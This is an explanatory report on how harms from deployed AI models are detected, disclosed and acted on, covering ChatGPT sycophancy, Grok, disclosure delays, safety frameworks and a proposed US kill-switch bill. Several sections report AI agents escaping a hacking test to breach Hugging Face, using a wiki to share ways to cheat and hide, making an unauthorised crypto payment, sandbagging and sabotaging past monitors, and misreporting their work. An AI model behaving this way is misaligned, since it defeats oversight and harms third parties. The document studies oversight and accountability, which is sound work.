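The last two rows come from *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also describes dozens of private suits filed by then. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT four months before Florida sued, but the states' complaints concern ChatGPT as a whole.

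In October 2025, OpenAI published the first figures on how common such crises were. It estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

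Any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis, so these figures do not show how many crises ChatGPT caused or worsened. One way to find out would be to give two versions of the model to randomly chosen users and compare the rates. Suppose the older version has a rate of *p*₁ = 0.15 per cent and a worse one raises it by a fifth, to *p*₂ = 0.18 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

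*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 290,000 users.

Both groups together would make up less than 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI could run the comparison in a week. But the result would be hard to interpret, because a model that made people more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts would raise the rate even if it helped them.

### What each source of evidence can show

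| Source | What it shows well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | How many people used a model and what they wrote | What users did afterwards |
| User complaints | Sudden, obvious faults | Harms that users enjoy or do not notice |
| Journalists | Individual cases in depth | How common such cases are |
| Outside researchers | Behaviour that leaves public traces | Private conversations |
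| Courts | Plaintiffs' chat histories and, eventually, internal documents | Harms that nobody sues over |
| Incident databases | Cases from many companies | Harms that the press has not covered |

Company logs are potentially the fastest source of evidence of harm, but only if someone searches them for the right thing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which AI models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood got worse as in others. In one case, it had written a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data.

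The system can find faults that nobody thought to test for, including some that users missed. It reads only conversations that users have allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models, so it excludes anyone who opts out. A more serious limitation is that it starts from signs of displeasure. A user who is delighted when a model tells them they are a prophet would show none, at least at first. The thumbs-up signal had the same weakness in April 2025.

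Staff at AI companies also find some harms by reading conversations, though sometimes too late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

Journalists found the delusion cases by talking to users and families, and logs cannot replace those conversations. A few severe cases are enough to justify an investigation, as they would be for a drug, but they cannot show how common the harm is.

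Court cases are slow, and the number filed is a poor measure of the evidence. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share the same outside lawyers and contain long identical passages. So they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent findings. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of those plaintiffs, announced three suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI replied to the states that it had built protections for teenagers and that no system could be perfect. A trial could test both accounts against the company's internal documents, which outsiders otherwise rarely see.

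Incident databases draw on press reports and can add errors of their own. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took over a German programming wiki called DseWiki. The OECD's incident monitor created at least three entries for this incident. The AI-written summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and the one in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges it with a separate attack on another company. Anyone using these entries to calculate how long harms take to discover would count one incident three times and overestimate the delay by years.

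### Knowing the exposure but not the outcome

The developer of a hosted model can measure its use almost exactly by counting accounts, conversations and hours, and can tell which version answered each message. But the developer seldom learns what happened to the users. Its logs look the same whether someone who stopped writing recovered, switched to a competitor or died.

Drug regulators have the opposite problem, since their reports describe the injury but not how many people took the drug. Insurance claims provide some of that missing information for medicines, but no comparable dataset links chatbot use to medical records. Creating one would require linking people's private conversations to their health histories, which many users would reasonably refuse.

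For an open-weight model, nobody knows how much it is used or how often it causes harm. The developer can count downloads, but a single copy may serve a million people or never run. Users may have retrained or renamed the model, and their conversations are private. A harm may come to light only if a victim, a journalist or the police happen to identify the model involved.

### Why it is hard to blame a particular model

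Unlike patients, who can usually name the drug they took, ChatGPT users may not know which version of the model answered them. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name, and it admitted that its release notes for the April update lacked detail. In the week of that update, the same user could have used the old version, the new version with its original system prompt, and the new version with a corrected prompt. A complaint that mentions only ChatGPT and April could be about any of the three.

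A product may also combine several models, for instance by sending easy questions to a cheaper one, and outsiders see only the answer. Two people using the same version of ChatGPT can get different replies if its memory feature has stored different things about them. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The developer can resolve much of this from its logs. Sheahan reports that the AI reviewers could pick out known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversation text alone. For example, GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements but drew more criticism for its tone. An outside researcher would need access to the same conversations to check whether delusions became rarer after GPT-4o.

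Sycophancy also affects models from more than one company. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman that a proper solution would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Georgetown Law cites 2023 Anthropic research in which models trained to predict human preferences sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. When every chatbot shares a fault, comparing them does not reveal it. The reporting ratios used for drugs would not reveal it either, because if delusions made up the same share of complaints about every chatbot, each would have a ratio of 1 however many people became ill.

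Even when the right model version is known, the cause of a person's illness may remain uncertain. Someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day may have become ill because of it, may be using it that much because they were already ill, or may have had an existing illness that the chatbot made worse. A chat history can show that the model encouraged a delusion, but not what would have happened without it.

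### The gap between what companies know and what the public knows

A harm can stay hidden because the company has not noticed it or has not told anyone. OpenAI's 2026 incidents give a rough measure of how long detection and disclosure take. Most involved models in training or internal testing, so they are better evidence about these delays than about harm to customers.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
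|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Agents take over DseWiki | Mainly 24 May–22 June 2026 | Disputed, possibly by 22 June | 4 September |
| A model spends cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June 2026 | September | Mid-October |

In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the delay came before OpenAI knew of its own role. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, it found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day after that. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

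The wiki case is more troubling because OpenAI may have known about it for much longer. The agents used DseWiki as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. According to Willison, the agents started posting on 24 May, a human moderator noticed on 2 June, and about 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

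Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Seetharaman and Satter first reported the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It confirmed the incident the next day and conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

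The server records suggest that OpenAI knew earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes from this and other evidence that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach in July. If it knew by 22 June, the public learned 74 days later. The timing of the visits is strong circumstantial evidence, but it does not establish what senior managers knew. In a letter on 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it found out.

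A regulator may also learn about a harm before the public does. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki, but would not say when.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment using a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September, after it had released GPT-5.6 Sol, so customers were using a model from this family before the company knew about the incident. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of which the company had found or disclosed months after they happened.

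*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the nonprofit evaluator METR, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect how much each company publishes, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that a developer is more dangerous. METR relies mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

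*Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary procedure that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 for disclosing such incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report a target of six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. These targets could shorten a delay like the one over DseWiki, but they would not have shortened the more than two months that passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the cryptocurrency payment.

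## Who decides whether a harmful model stays in use

Once evidence links a hosted model to a harm, the developer usually decides whether to leave the model in use, restrict it or withdraw it. The developer also earns money from the model. Governments or regulators forced the response, alone or together with the developer, in only four of the fourteen cases counted earlier.

A developer that withdraws a model may lose revenue and break customers' products, as O'Brien and colleagues warned, and may also face complaints from users who have grown fond of the model. A company that keeps selling a model after credible reports of injury gives future plaintiffs a stronger case, but announcing a withdrawal because of harm may prompt more people to sue. US federal courts do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, which reduces the legal risk of withdrawing a model but does not remove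 it.

Most of the continuing harm, meanwhile, falls on other people. Let *m* be the profit the developer would lose each month by withdrawing the model, *h* the monthly cost of the harm to everyone, and *s* the share of that cost the developer expects to bear through damages, fines and lost customers. On money alone, withdrawal pays when

*sh* > *m*.

Suppose a model earns $20 million a month and a replacement would keep 80 per cent of that, so *m*, the profit lost by switching, is $4 million. The harm costs $30 million a month, and the company expects to bear a tenth of it (*s*), or $3 million. It therefore keeps the model on sale, even though the harm exceeds the model's entire profit. If a better replacement would keep 90 per cent of the earnings, *m* falls to $2 million and the company withdraws the model, although the harm is unchanged. Even with the original replacement, the company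 would withdraw the model if lawsuits raised *s* to 15 per cent, because it would then expect to bear $4.5 million.

Companies also weigh other things, such as their staff's views, and nobody knows *s* in advance because court cases take years. Still, the inequality fits the pattern in the fourteen cases. Pausing a feature or restoring an earlier version costs little, but permanently withdrawing a popular model with no good substitute costs a lot.

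### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, adds that only paid subscribers got the model back, and they had to select it themselves.

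OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April. It removed the model in August as part of a product launch, so restoring it did not overturn a safety decision. The model went back on sale less than three weeks before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January 2026, effective 13 February. OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said it was now retiring the model because newer ones offered similar warmth and more control over tone, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not mention delusions, suicide or the lawsuits. Silberling notes that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model.

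Low use is a weaker explanation than it seems, because OpenAI had limited the model to subscribers who went looking for it. The share was also small only relative to ChatGPT's audience, since 0.1 per cent of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025 would be 800,000 people.

In the inequality, *m* had fallen close to zero by January. The timing is equally consistent with OpenAI worrying about harm but waiting until it had little to lose by withdrawing the model, and with OpenAI retiring old products for reasons unrelated to safety. Its internal documents might show which explanation is right if one of the lawsuits goes to trial.

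When users protested a second time, they objected partly to the newer model's comparatively cold personality (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This kind of fault is unusually hard to correct because loyal users are attached to the trait that critics regard as dangerous. Patients have no comparable reason to defend a drug's side effects. Most of the people who complained had probably not been harmed, and some had lost something real, but a company that counts protests will hear far more from them than from people whose delusions the model encouraged.

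The retirement was also only partial, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but continued to sell it through its programming interface (API), which other companies use to build their own products. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, updated after March 2026, still lists the retired models as available through the API. This suggests that OpenAI did not consider GPT-4o too dangerous to use.

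### Two restrictions on Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice restricted its chatbot Grok after a scandal. Late on 7 July 2025 it changed some of the code behind the version that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company traced the fault to a set of obsolete instructions that the update had reintroduced. It deleted them, reworked the system and published the new system prompt.

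xAI said in its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, pausing the replies was the right response, and withdrawing the model would have targeted the wrong component. But Musk said at the time that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked, which sounds more like a fault in the model. Outsiders could not check either account, so xAI decided both what had gone wrong and how much to switch off. It launched its next model, Grok 4, within days.

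The second scandal concerned a feature that worked as users wanted. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics called "monetizing abuse", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.

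The new restriction had gaps. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* explains that X blocked the generation of such images only where they are illegal, and that paid subscribers could otherwise keep creating and editing images. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), cites reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still produce images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. The changes had reportedly reached Grok's public account on X but not the separate Grok assistant.

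X tied the block to local law, which left each country's legislature to decide what harm was acceptable. A woman in a country without a law against sexual deepfakes got less protection than a woman in Britain, though the injury is the same. X also had a financial reason to keep the feature running elsewhere, because it sold image generation.

Regulators could punish the company but had less power to remove the feature quickly. Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it also had to explain the limits of the Online Safety Act, which Parliament did not write with chatbots in mind. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). X had changed Grok 12 days earlier.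 The threat of a penalty and the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia probably hastened that change, but no regulator had yet completed an investigation.

### The Hugging Face breach and GPT-5.6 Sol

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, with some of its usual refusals reduced for the test. A more capable research model, which the company never meant to release, did most of the damage.

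Quartz (2026) reports that Sol reached the general public on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved a broad release. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two days later. OpenAI left the service unchanged. It reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the events did not affect the functionality or availability of its products.

OpenAI took much stronger action inside the company, where it could act without cutting off any customers. It deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and barred researchers from using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August.

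OpenAI's case for leaving Sol in use depends on the difference between a model and a product. Customers reach Sol through ChatGPT and other services, which add hidden instructions, filters and monitoring. The company had left these protections out of the test. When it later recreated the conditions, it found that ChatGPT's normal setup could cut a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the breach.

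Without those safeguards, Sol was prone to the behaviour. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation and planted tempting targets nearby, and Sol went after them in 56 per cent of runs. The safeguards kept this fault in the model from reaching customers. Even after a hundredfold reduction, many millions of tasks can still produce some failures.

OpenAI also made its decision before it knew that a model from the Sol family had spent cryptocurrency without permission in June. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behavior, but OpenAI alone decided whether Sol stayed on sale. Its choice was defensible on the evidence it has published, though it produced most of that evidence after the decision.

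### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October 2026. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI thought the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

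GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, stayed available, although it had a disclosed weakness of its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When tests instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI released it anyway because it behaved better than Sol overall, respected security limits more reliably and came with extra monitoring.

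OpenAI had also delayed parts of that model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the August slowdown may have been the first public example of a leading developer delaying a model because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI thus delayed one model, cancelled another and left Sol on sale, all within about three months. A model is easier to stop before release because nobody depends on it yet, so no customer loses a service and no user misses its personality. The company also gives up revenue it hoped for rather than revenue it already has, and its previous model is still on sale. In this case OpenAI had newer models too, since it had launched two further GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

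The burden of proof also shifts after release. Staff who favour a launch have to show that the model meets a standard, and doubt can be enough to stop it. Once the model is in use, critics generally have to show that it is causing harm, and doubt becomes a reason to leave it alone. A company could apply the same standard at both points, but the people who suffer from a mistake and complain about it are different before and after release.

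One company's decisions over a single summer are weak evidence for a general rule. The faults also differed, since GPT-6.1 Astra misled users about its own work, whereas Sol misbehaved with its safeguards turned down. OpenAI might have applied one consistent standard to both and reached the same decisions. Companies also don't always find it easy to hold a model back. In April 2025, OpenAI released the sycophantic update despite its testers' doubts. Zeff describes the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a rare case.

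The researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but wanted someone other than the company to make it. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, called for independent oversight of how developers reach such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, thought it peculiar that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Carmakers also have to recall cars they have already sold if the brakes prove faulty, while AI developers have made fewer promises about withdrawing models already in use.

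### What developers have promised

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities and the protections a model must have once it acquires them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep within their own limits. OpenAI's framework mainly sets conditions for release. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, so OpenAI had to show before launch that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

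In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to replacing a deployed model with a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger safeguards and no interim measure was adequate. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI make a similar commitment. They agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta declined.

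These promises cover only some of the harms in the cases above. The frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or carry out large-scale cyberattacks. They offer little protection to people whose delusions a chatbot encourages or whose photographs another user alters. The developer also sets most of the thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them.

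A developer can also rewrite its framework. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that relies more on published risk reports and less on commitments to stop. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include disclosing the change publicly.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An early dispute arose over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI classed as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that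 could also operate on their own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

If a company can explain an unclear promise in a document it publishes with the model, outsiders will struggle to hold it to the original text. The dispute was about the conditions for launching a model. A duty to withdraw one would be even harder to enforce, because "as necessary" and "no longer acceptable" are more open to interpretation than a list of safeguards.

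OpenAI made more specific promises after the Hugging Face breach. When an automated monitor raises one of its most serious alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. The company is working towards systems that would shut down severe cases automatically. Similar monitoring of GPT-6 Astra can stop a customer's task. These measures could act much faster than a committee, but they stop only a particular task or test run and leave the model available to everyone else.

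### Legal powers over deployed models

Article 93 of the EU AI Act provides the most direct power to withdraw a general-purpose model. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request that a provider comply with its ordinary duties under the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk identified in an official evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

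Although the Act calls this a request, a company that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. All fourteen cases counted earlier predate that, which is one reason the Commission used the law on platforms against Grok. The long process of evaluation, then dialogue, then request also suits a slow, disputed risk better than an emergency.

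US regulators have no general power to withdraw an AI model because it is harmful. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models built from improperly obtained data. It reasons that a company that obtained people's data improperly should lose the algorithms it built from the data as well as the data itself.

| Company | Conduct | What the FTC required |
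|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about facial recognition | Deletion of the facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without their parents' consent | Deletion of the data and algorithms, and a $1.5 million penalty |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | A five-year ban on such use, and deletion of the images and algorithms |

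Each company accepted the order in a settlement. The Rite Aid order is the closest to a withdrawal for harm, because staff had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent shoppers. However, the pharmacy chain had stopped using the system in 2020, three years before the FTC acted. All three orders concerned narrow systems. A court would probably look much more closely at an order to destroy a large language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that thousands of businesses might use. The legal theory also fits poorly where a company gathered its data lawfully and the model later proved dangerous.

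### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would give the US government explicit power to switch off a model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) quotes Lieu's description of a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The draft is dated 13 July, so Lieu's office had written it before the public knew about the breach.

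The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and offer them through a hosted or similar service. Those companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. The government would also consider requiring graduated responses, from slowing a model down to moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

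The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
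- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The thresholds are uneven. A single act of concealment would qualify under the third heading even if it hurt no one, though unintended conduct that killed nine people would not qualify under the second. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so a minor case of concealment should not lead to a full shutdown, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

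A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, so in practice the company would have to switch off the model before its request was decided. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which would let investigators study the fault, whereas an FTC deletion order destroys that evidence.

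Under the bill, a company that ignored an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. If it earned more than that each day from the model, it might lose less by paying than by complying, at least until the Attorney General obtained a court order, which the bill also allows.

None of the cases described above would clearly have triggered the power.

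| Case | Closest trigger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and users' suicides | Ten deaths from unintended conduct | The government would have to link the deaths to the model and add up cases involving separate users |
| Grok's sexualised images | $100 million in damage | Users asked for the images, and the injury is hard to price |
| GPT-6 Astra evading monitors | Concealment | It happened in tests |
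| The Hugging Face breach | Loss of control | It began in a test, and the main model was not on the market |

The last two rows depend on a rule that an incident counts only if it takes place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible because if OpenAI risked a shutdown order whenever a test showed that a model could hide from its monitors, it would have reason to stop running such tests.

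But the Hugging Face breach started in a structured test and did its damage outside it, and the wording of the exclusion supports two readings. OpenAI could argue that it covers everything the models did while attempting the assigned task. The government could answer that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had reached another company's computers. Congress could resolve this ambiguity by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment. Even then, the research model might fall outside the bill because OpenAI never offered it to customers.

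In August 2026, Lieu was pressing for the House to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Does AI Need A Kill Switch?* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its two-year term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The case against a government off-switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for an AI kill switch leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. They acknowledge the public concern behind these proposals. In a September poll, six in ten American adults considered it at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development.

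H.R. 9917 specifies who decides more clearly than the other two. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. All four are political appointees, and no court or independent panel would review the evidence beforehand. A government could use the power against a company it disliked, or threaten to use it to win some other concession.

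The bill is less clear about what the order would turn off. It covers an "artificial intelligence system", which can be a model or any software or hardware that uses one to run autonomously. A single model can support a chatbot, a coding tool and thousands of products from other companies, and an official might have to decide within hours which of these to stop. Hospitals or power companies could be among the customers. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

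The trigger is also broad. AI models routinely pursue goals their developers did not intend, for instance by cheating on a coding task to pass its tests. Read literally, the bill could count that as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but they don't limit the definition.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that such a mechanism would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. It opens with a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The scenario shows a real limit of the bill, because an order to a company achieves nothing if the company has lost control of its machines. It is a weaker objection to requiring a shutdown mechanism in advance, since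 the bill would require companies to keep that mechanism working.

Supporters of H.R. 9917 can reply that the US government can already force models offline, under fewer rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein about the export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. The bill would list triggers, require proportionality and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court.

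This is a good argument for having a statute, but it only partly supports this bill. The bill would not repeal the export-control powers, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could keep using the old one. To constrain the government, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only route, or at least apply the same safeguards to both.

Another reply is that having a switch is a separate question from using it. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should build the technical, institutional and legal capacity to impose strict limits before they have the political will to impose them. Bourgon was talking about restricting the development and spread of the most powerful systems, according to the transcript at openparliament.ca,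 which is a much larger task than withdrawing one product. The same reasoning supports the less controversial half of H.R. 9917. Congress could require companies to maintain and test a working shutdown mechanism while still debating who may order its use.

### Makena and contested withdrawals

Most drug withdrawals are formally the manufacturer's decision, but many companies act under pressure because the regulator could revoke the approval they need to sell the drug. AI developers generally need no such approval to release a model, so a regulator has less leverage when it asks them to withdraw one.

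When a drug company resists withdrawal, the process can take years. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and required a further trial to confirm that it worked. In that trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0 per cent of those given Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those given a placebo, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

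| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The manufacturer announces that the trial has failed |
| October 2019 | FDA advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place, and advisers vote 14 to 1 for withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws its approval |

The process took four years from the failed trial and 30 months from the formal proposal, and doctors could prescribe Makena throughout. Covis, which owned the drug by then, offered to withdraw it only a month before the final decision.

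The dispute was about whether Makena worked, so the FDA had less reason to hurry than it would with a drug that was killing patients. US law lets the health secretary immediately suspend a drug that poses an imminent hazard, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Some doctors also joined the manufacturer in defending Makena, arguing that the failed trial had included too few of the American women at highest risk and that no other approved treatment existed.

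Under H.R. 9917, an AI developer that objected to a government order would have to cut off its users before contesting it, whereas Makena's owners kept selling the drug while they contested its withdrawal. If the order were mistaken, users could lose the model for a week before the Secretary had to reply, and for longer if the case went to court.

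## Switching a model off and reaching every copy

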